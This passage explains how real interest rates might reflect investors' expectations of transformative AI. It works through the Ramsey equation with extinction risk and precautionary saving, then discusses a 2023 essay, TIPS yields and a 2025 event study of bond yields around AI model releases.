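Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\theta$ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. Someone who expects to be either far richer or dead in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Expecting very good or very bad outcomes from AI therefore pushes interest rates up, whereas share prices could rise or fall.

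If $\rho$ is 1%, $\theta$ is 1, the chance of extinction is negligible and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If they expected growth of 2% for five years and then 10% for five years, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 7%. Even a modest probability of such a boom should noticeably raise long-term rates. Chow and colleagues show that real rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. In the 2023 essay, they argued that rates were far too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within about thirty years.

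The equation leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more as a precaution. Including it subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2\sigma^2$ from the real rate, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. With $\theta$ at 2, raising $\sigma$ from 2% to 10% lowers the rate by about 1.9 percentage points. People who expect AI to take their jobs would also save more, even if they thought the economy would boom. Low rates could therefore mean that investors expect AI to be risky or its gains to be narrowly shared.

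Investors can also be wrong. A minority who expect transformative AI can bet on higher rates, but they may have to wait a decade to be proved right and risk large losses in the meantime. Bond prices then mostly reflect what everyone else believes. This makes them limited evidence about AI itself, though they may still be a fair guide to what most investors expect.

Real rates also respond to inflation policy, government borrowing and investment in AI that is far from transformative. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about −1% in late 2021 to about 2% in 2023. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release, as the Federal Reserve fought inflation, but a trend-break test centred on the release would still find a large shift.

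Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi try to remove these other influences in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at the days around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model above, this would mean that investors had reduced their growth forecasts or come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. This evidence is limited because there were few releases and other news also moves bond prices over several weeks. But if each new model had convinced investors that explosive growth was closer, we would expect yields to have risen.
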